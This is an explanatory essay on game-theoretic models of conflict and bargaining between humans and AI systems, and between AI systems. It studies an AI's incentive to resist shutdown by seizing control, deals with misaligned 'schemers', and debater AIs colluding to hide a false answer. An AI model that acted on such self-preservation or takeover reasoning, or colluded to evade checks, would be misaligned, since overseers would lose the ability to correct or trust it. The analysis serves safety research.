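Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts with the AI's decision to resist shutdown. A system earns 1 in each period while it runs, and values a payoff in the next period at γ times the same payoff now. Humans shut it down with probability p in each period. It can instead seize control, which costs C and the current period's earnings but always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown. Its incentive to confront humans is

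Δ = [γ/(1 − γ) − C] − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The part in square brackets is the value of seizing control, and the rest is the value of cooperating. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 10, the two values are 89 and 50.25, so Δ is 38.75. This system would fight at any cost below 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a system would fight only at a cost below 3.74, because it gives less weight to the future it would lose.

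Saklakov then puts the system in a game with humans, who can trust it or try to shut it down first. If Δ is negative, the system cooperates with humans who trust it, and humans prefer to trust a cooperative system. Peace is therefore an equilibrium, though mutual conflict is another, as in other assurance games (stag hunts). If Δ is positive, the system fights humans who trust it. Humans foresee this and strike first, so no peaceful equilibrium exists. Saklakov also says none exists when Δ = 0, but peace is still a Nash equilibrium in that case, though a precarious one, because an indifferent system gains nothing by fighting.

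The two models differ in the payoffs from attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein give either side 5,000 for attacking, more than the 3,000 it gets from peace. In Saklakov's game, humans who shut down a cooperative system are worse off than if they had trusted it, because they lose its services. The AI also does worse by attacking when Δ is negative. Both sides' payoffs matter, because if only the AI's payoff from a one-sided attack fell from 5,000 to 2,500 in Salib and Goldstein's table, humans would still attack and the AI would still fight back. Whether humans gain by shutting down a cooperative system depends largely on whether they have a better replacement.

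Saklakov's condition for conflict also assumes that p, the risk of shutdown per period, stays the same even when humans trust the system. If humans never shut down a system they trusted, cooperation would be worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and seizing control at most 99, so peace would always be an equilibrium. With C = 10, a shutdown risk below about 0.12 percent per period is enough. A credible right not to be shut down would therefore bring peace in this model, but not reliably in Salib and Goldstein's, where the AI would also benefit from the resources that humans use.

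Assuming that the AI always wins also makes conflict more likely. In the example with C = 10, if a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would need a 61 percent chance of success to prefer fighting.

### Why two sides might fight anyway

Suppose a war between humans and AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent. Salib and Goldstein use this example to show that the destruction of resources in war creates a bargaining range.

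The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight if there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. He identified three possible reasons: private information that the sides have an incentive to misrepresent, an inability to commit to a deal, and stakes that they can't divide.

Private information can prevent a deal even when a bargaining range exists. Suppose a prize is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the AI knows it would win half the time, so it won't accept less than 0.4. If humans believe it would win only 20 percent of the time, they won't offer more than 0.3. The AI can't convince them just by announcing its strength, because a weaker system would make the same announcement. Demonstrating its strength might help, but could also show humans how to defend themselves. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad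 privacy rights for AI systems because secrecy would make their capabilities harder to estimate.

Fearon thought indivisible stakes were a less convincing explanation for war, since states can usually compensate each other or link one issue to another. The same may be true of humans and AI systems. Humans either retrain a system or they don't, but they could compensate it by preserving a copy of the original or giving it computing time later.

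Commitment problems are harder to solve, and one of them explains Salib and Goldstein's first table. Each side would get 5,000 from a surprise attack, but peace produces only 6,000 in total, so no division can give both sides enough to renounce attacking. Trade can solve this only by raising the total above 10,000. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) cites the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's related warning that even a short period of mutual vulnerability could push humans and AI into war. The paper proposes analysing the relationship with other solution concepts, including the Berge equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best one for the other player. Mutual restraint is such an equilibrium in the first table, but the concept assumes goodwill that a misaligned system may lack.

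In an earlier paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applied Fearon's theory to AI. He argued that information failures and commitment problems would be especially likely between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and could increase quickly.

### When the AI is getting stronger

A rapid increase in one side's power can cause a war even if both sides have complete information. Suppose humans and an AI bargain over a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The AI would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes all remaining prizes.

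If humans fight immediately, they expect a payoff of 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and the AI expects 0.3. If they wait, the AI can get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting in the second period, so it won't accept less. Humans can then keep at most 0.3 of the second prize. Even if they take all of the first prize, their total is only 1.3, which is less than 1.5, so they fight immediately.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 1.6 and the AI 0.4 over the two periods. But the AI would have to accept 0.4 in the second period, when it could get 0.7 by fighting. Humans have no reason to believe it would accept this unless it can bind its future self in a way they can verify.

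Peace becomes possible if something limits the AI's chance of winning in the second period to 0.6, because humans can then keep up to 0.5 of the second prize. Unlike Sparta facing a growing Athens, developers can slow the shift in power by training more powerful systems more slowly, at least if they can restrain their rivals. Raising the AI's cost of fighting in the second period from 0.1 to 0.3 would have the same effect as limiting its chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which might harm the AI far more than it harmed people.

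They also argue that rights based on trade avoid the danger of shifting power, because trade benefits both sides. In the example, whether trade avoids the danger depends on how much it is worth and who gets the gains. Suppose peace adds g to the second prize. If humans get all of g, and the AI gets only the 0.7 it could win by fighting, g must be at least 0.2 to make waiting worthwhile. If the two sides equally split everything they gain by avoiding war in the second period, g must be at least 0.6.

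### Deals with systems that may be misaligned

Humans could also try to make deals before the balance of power changes. *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposed paying misaligned systems that are too weak to count on taking over to work honestly or reveal their misalignment. The payment might be money, computing time or a share of future wealth.

A weak system has a reason to accept, because it may expect its developer to replace it before it becomes stronger. But it also has to believe that it will get paid. Suppose there is one prize of 1, the AI would win a conflict with probability q, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Humans offer a share s, which the AI expects to receive with probability b. Humans will offer no more than q + 0.1, and the AI accepts only if bs is at least q − 0.1. A deal therefore requires b to be at least (q − 0.1)/(q + 0.1):

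| AI's chance of winning | Trust needed for a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 78% |

An early deal needs much less trust than a later one, because the AI gives up less by accepting it. Even so, an AI system has little way of checking an offer when its developers control everything it sees, since they could have invented the offer as a test. A developer might earn some trust by never making false offers, keeping a public record of the promises it has honoured, and placing the payment with an independent trustee. The trustee would need legal authority to pay even after the developer had lost interest in the deal. Current law makes this arrangement harder because an AI system can't enforce a contract.

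Humans also have reasons to doubt a deal with an AI system. They can pay for work they can check, such as a proof or a repaired security flaw, but hidden sabotage would be difficult to detect. Paying for confessions also encourages false ones, since a well-behaved system could claim to be misaligned to get the money. Developers would therefore have to pay for evidence of misalignment, such as a working demonstration of how the system had evaded their tests.

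Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AI systems rights early would make humans more credible. Humans could simply exploit a weak system, so sharing the proceeds with it would be a costly signal that they meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein also argue that early rights would carry little risk, because humans would probably unite to override those rights if an AI did something frightening. But an AI can rely less on rights that humans can easily withdraw.

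### Whether rights would speed up the shift

Contract and property rights let an AI system accumulate money, which it could spend on computing power, influence or weapons. If this spending raised its chance of winning in the second period from 0.8 to 0.9, trade would have to add at least 0.3 to the second prize instead of 0.2, even if humans got all the gains. If humans and the AI system shared the gains equally, the minimum would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

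Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a conflict is practically certain, so in the worst case rights only delay it. But delay can leave humans worse off. In the example, they expect 1.5 from fighting at once but only 1.1 if they take the whole first prize and fight in the second period. The reply also depends on the original game being a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt in which both sides would have kept the peace, rights that make the AI stronger could cause a war.

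Their other answer is to attach duties to the rights. An AI might lose its property or its right to trade if it improved itself without human oversight, bought weapons or hid how it used its computing power. The penalty would depend on how much the violation helped it gain power, since there might be no immediate harm. Such rules could slow the shift in power while humans can still enforce them. But neither these rules nor a contract not to attack can restrain an AI that is strong enough to ignore the courts.

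### Rights with an off-switch

Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have warned that AI rights could interfere with a mandatory off-switch. Alexander and Simon respond that this depends on the kind of right and the kind of switch. A government can dissolve a corporation, so corporate-style rights wouldn't prevent it from shutting down an AI. A conflict arises only if the law recognises some future systems as natural persons, with a right to continued existence that no government can revoke.

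Alexander and Simon argue that even then, US law would allow a reversible suspension in almost every case where safety required it, although permanent deletion might be harder to justify. They compare suspension to quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict a person's liberty to protect others, and they would require regular safety reviews. They don't advocate building systems that would qualify for such rights, but they suggest that if someone does, only irrevocable rights may reliably lead to cooperation in life-or-death conflicts.

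A reversible switch also gives a system less reason to resist, as in the earlier example of the shutdown button. In Saklakov's example with C = 10, if the system expects a suspension to preserve 90 percent of the value of continuing to operate, a 1 percent risk of suspension is equivalent to a 0.1 percent risk of deletion. The incentive to fight then falls from 38.75 to about −2, and peace becomes an equilibrium.

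The system would have to believe that humans would eventually switch it back on. That is plausible for a system suspended by mistake or during a routine check, but much less so for one with dangerous goals, because humans who reviewed it accurately would find a good reason to keep it off.

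## Commitments and bargaining between AI systems

AI systems that act for different owners will sometimes want the same thing, such as computing power or a larger share of a legal settlement. They can bargain or fight over it, as humans and AI systems can with each other. They may also be able to bind themselves to a policy and let the other side verify it, which people can rarely do.

Suppose two systems, A and B, can either divide 100 between them or fight and get 10 each. Both prefer any split that gives each more than 10 to fighting, so the question is which split they will choose.

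### Two classical answers

In 1950 John Nash proposed four conditions for a reasonable agreement. It should leave no gains unused and treat sides in identical positions identically. It also shouldn't depend on the scale used to measure each side's payoff, or on options the two sides wouldn't have chosen anyway. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If A gets a, that product is (a − 10)(90 − a), which is highest at a = 50. If A would get 30 from a fight instead of 10, the product becomes (a − 30)(90 − a) and A gets 60.

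Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes how the two sides reach an agreement, which Nash's solution does not. The sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the prize by a factor δ. Let δ = 0.9, and let x be the share that a proposer can keep. The responder could refuse and become the proposer in the next round, which is worth 0.9x now, so it accepts 0.9x and nothing less. Therefore x = 100 − 0.9x, which gives the first proposer 52.6 and the responder 47.4. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the responder accepts at once. Being more patient than the other side increases a side's share. If B's factor were 0.8 and A made the first offer, A would get 71.

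The payoff from fighting matters less here than in Nash's solution. A responder that could get 10 or 30 by walking away and fighting would still accept 47.4. But suppose delay doesn't reduce the value being divided, and each refusal instead carries a 10 percent risk that talks collapse into conflict. If A would get 30 from the conflict and B would get 10, A's opening offer gives A 61.6, close to the 60 it gets in Nash's solution. A side's strength in a fight therefore affects the bargain more when a fight could start by accident than when one side would have to choose to start it.

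Rubinstein also assumes that each side knows the other's patience and that neither can bind itself to an offer. A could threaten to fight unless it gets 70, but the threat is not credible because A would rather keep negotiating after a refusal.

### When both sides commit

Now let each system either commit irrevocably to demanding 70 or stay flexible. Two flexible systems split the prize equally, and a flexible system concedes to a committed one:

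| | B commits to 70 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 70 | 10, 10 | 70, 30 |
| A stays flexible | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

This demand game is a version of chicken. If B sees A's commitment before choosing, it accepts 30, so the commitment prevents a fight by settling who gets what, though not fairly. If the systems choose without seeing each other's choice, both may commit. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each commits half the time, so they fight in a quarter of cases and average 40 each, 10 less than if neither could commit.

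Even a short delay in verifying commitments can lead two AI systems to make incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems describes two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns what the other has done.

Each system has a reason to keep its commitment unconditional, even though both could avoid conflict by promising to drop demands that turn out to be incompatible. A rival that knows about such a promise can safely demand more.

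### Programs that read each other

Commitments can also depend on what the other side has committed to. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this can produce cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In his model, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

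In the first race between two developers, each got 5 if both were Safe and 3.5 if both were Fast, while a lone Fast developer got 7 and its rival nothing. Let both developers submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, play Safe. Otherwise, play Fast.*

Both developers play Safe and get 5 each. If one submits a different program, the other plays Fast and the first gets at most 3.5, so neither gains by switching.

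This program is fragile because it requires an exact match. An extra space or a renamed variable makes both developers play Fast, even if the two programs would otherwise behave identically. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program that plays Safe only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will play Safe against it. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

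*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that two copies of the program can cooperate, even though each must first prove what the other will do, provided that they can search through long enough proofs. The result relies on Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs play Safe. A proof of it would lead both to play Safe, which would make it true. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both programs find it.

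Another program plays Safe with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When it meets itself, the two copies simulate each other in nested runs until one run plays Safe at random, and the rest copy that choice. With ε = 0.05, a developer that always played Fast against this program would get about 3.7, less than the 5 from cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that this program also cooperates with proof-based programs, so two developers wouldn't have to agree on a design in advance.

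Cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for people. For example, two debaters that could read each other's code might be able to rely on each other to stay silent about a false answer. Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency led to more cooperation in experiments with simple programs that had only partial information about their opponents. They suggest limiting what AI systems can learn about each other when one is meant to check the other's work.

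Program equilibrium also does little to settle how a prize is divided. If two sides are dividing 100 and each would get 10 from a fight, suitable programs can sustain any split that gives each side at least 10. The two sides still have to choose one of these splits, and incompatible choices can lead to a fight.

### Bargaining before the programs are known

In Tennenholtz's game, both players submit their programs at the same time, and the solution assumes that they reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni (2026) drops both assumptions in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. The model has two phases, separated by the time T when both systems first know exactly which program the other has committed to.

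After T, the programs bargain. They report their demands and what they will do if talks fail, which may be to fight or to leave the resource alone. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If each locks in a demand that the other won't meet, both carry out their fallback plans.

A program can respond to what it learns about its opponent. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. It would therefore take all 100 from a program that accepts any offer and fight one that insists on 70.

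Most of the strategy comes before T, when each system can make a commitment, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

Commitments may be partial. System A might rule out accepting less than 40 and decide the rest of its program once it knows more. If B learns of this in time, it has no reason to commit to demanding 70, because that would now bring it 10. If B has already committed to 70, A's minimum causes the fight it was meant to prevent. A system could also hand its remaining decisions to a successor with particular goals, or its developers could put a norm of impartial bargaining into a document that outsiders can audit.

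Closing a channel can be useful because a commitment influences only those who know about it. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might commit to a high demand first, expecting her to adapt. If she closes the channel and he knows that she can't see his commitment, he has less reason to make it. The danger is that Bob might close his channel too, so that both commit without knowing what the other has done.

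DiGiovanni doesn't assume an equilibrium because that would require the systems to have accurate beliefs about each other's programs before T, or some other way to coordinate. Suppose each system in the demand game thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other will stay flexible. Committing to 70 then has an expected payoff of 58, compared with 46 for staying flexible, so both commit and each get 10. Each has chosen well given its beliefs, but the beliefs are wrong. Greater intelligence might not prevent this. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even extremely capable agents might start with different assumptions or reason differently when their computing power is limited.

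The model leaves out

- reputation, because only two systems interact at a time
- private information and commitments that are only partly credible
- the choices of the systems' developers, such as whether to train them to cooperate.

Reputation could make conflict more or less likely. A system that will bargain with many others may avoid a damaging fight now, or may start one to show that it doesn't back down. The model is purely qualitative, so it identifies ways bargaining could fail without estimating how likely they are.

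A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposes making failure partial, with penalties that grow as the demands overlap more. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both sides demand 51 out of 100, each ends up with 47. The penalties grow quickly, though. Demands of 60 leave each side with 20, and demands of 67 leave nothing, so the rule helps only if the two sides nearly agree.

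### Changing what a threat would destroy

If bargaining might fail, the two sides could try to make failure less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a surrogate goal in a 2017 post. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would not harm Bob.

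Suppose Bob loses 200 when his agent gives in, which happens 70 percent of the time, and 300 when the advertisements run. His expected loss is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 300 = 230. If Alice threatens to burn money instead and the agent responds in the same way, his expected loss falls to 0.7 × 200 = 140. Alice gets her way and spends $100 just as often as before. This would leave her indifferent between the two threats, so Bob may have to make the new one slightly more attractive to her.

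In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the agent's surrogate goal is to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres are so rare that the goal doesn't affect the agent's ordinary work. But threateners have to believe that the agent cares about the sphere. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that they normally judge an agent's goals by its behaviour. A goal that never affects behaviour gives them no evidence that the agent has it. AI systems with goals that outsiders can inspect would avoid this problem.

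DiGiovanni doesn't expect private information to change which remedies are most promising, but it can make surrogate goals less effective. Alice may stick with her original threat because she knows the advertisements would be cheaper for her than Bob thinks. Under the formula in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), Bob's saving of 90 is multiplied by the chance that she prefers the surrogate threat, so an 80 percent chance reduces it to 72. He could raise that chance by making the surrogate threat cheaper for her, but this would strengthen her bargaining position.

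### An improvement that needs no forecast

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalise the idea. In their example, two countries want the same desert and leave the decision to representatives, who can send an army to claim it or only to defend their own borders:

| | Claim | Defend |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Defend | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

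The countries could also send a political leader without an army to make the claim. If neither sends an army, the payoffs are the same as in the table, except that each country gets 1 when both make a claim, because rival claims no longer cause a war. Normally neither would disarm, because an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5.

The two parliaments therefore agree to allow only the unarmed options, but to reward their representatives as if two rival claims were still worth −3. The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that when both make a claim, their countries get 1 instead of −3.

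If each representative makes a claim a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know how often the representatives make claims, because no combination of choices leaves either country worse off than before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. (A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

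The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise, a country could cheat by sending its army. Programs that read each other's code could enforce this condition.

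Many conflicts have no harmless substitute as convenient as an unarmed claim. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players choose between symbolic moves, which a contract then turns into real actions and payments. In one game of chicken, the players collide if both dare, and each gets −9. The contract replaces this result with a weighted coin toss between the collision and an outcome worth 3 to each, which raises their average payoff to −2. It raises the other payoffs in proportion, except those already at their maximum, so the new game has the same structure as the old one. In tests on randomly generated games, such payments made safe improvements much more common.

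### If cheaper conflict encourages higher demands

These schemes work only if demands don't rise when failure becomes less harmful. Suppose the systems in the demand game agree on a milder form of conflict that leaves each with 30 instead of 10. If they still commit to 70 half the time, their average payoff rises from 40 to 45. But if they take the milder conflict into account, committing is never worse than conceding, because conflict and conceding to a system that commits are both worth 30. If both systems then always commit, each gets 30, less than the average of 40 before the agreement.

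The agreement must therefore leave the demands to a delegate that still treats conflict as worth 10. This may not be enough, because an owner who knows about the agreement could choose a more aggressive delegate. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two possible safeguards. One requires a system to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. The stricter one also requires this to be the demand the system would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse to join. A system that demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded 50 without the scheme, meets only the first requirement. Its higher demand could cause a real fight with a counterpart that hasn't joined.

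The two sides might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that renegotiate after their demands clash. For example, one system might demand 50 percent and the other 80 percent, backed by a doomsday device. If both use renegotiation programs, they keep their demands but agree to fight without the device. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a version of this method leaves neither side worse off than if it had conceded completely, and under certain conditions each side prefers to use it. Those conditions include simultaneous commitments and the ability to verify what the other program would have done in different circumstances. The Center acknowledges that one version needs repair because it gives an aggressive counterpart too little to lose.

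Oesterheld himself raised the further objection that an improvement on the default isn't necessarily a player's best option. Both countries prefer the unarmed game to the armed one, but each might do even better by binding its representative to claim the desert whatever happens. The theory compares two ways of delegating a decision but doesn't explain why a country would delegate it at all.

### Language models with a surrogate goal

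Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a surrogate threat as they would to the original. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to harm the model's user or to burn an equal amount of money, and sampled 20 responses to each threat. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old.

Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples and splitting the task into three separate prompts both brought responses to surrogate and ordinary threats much closer together. In the three-prompt method, the model identified a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Training matched the responses slightly better, but the three-prompt method had fewer side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a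 threat, the three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 percent for training.

Before the researchers adjusted the instructions given to the models, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The new instructions corrected both problems, so the experiment shows that a model can copy its responses from one kind of threat to another, but not that those responses are sensible. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might call the police or run advertisements of its own. It is less clear what the matching response to a threat to burn money would be.

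The experiment also had no one in Alice's role. A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes he has it and changes her threat accordingly, but the scenarios fixed her response in advance.
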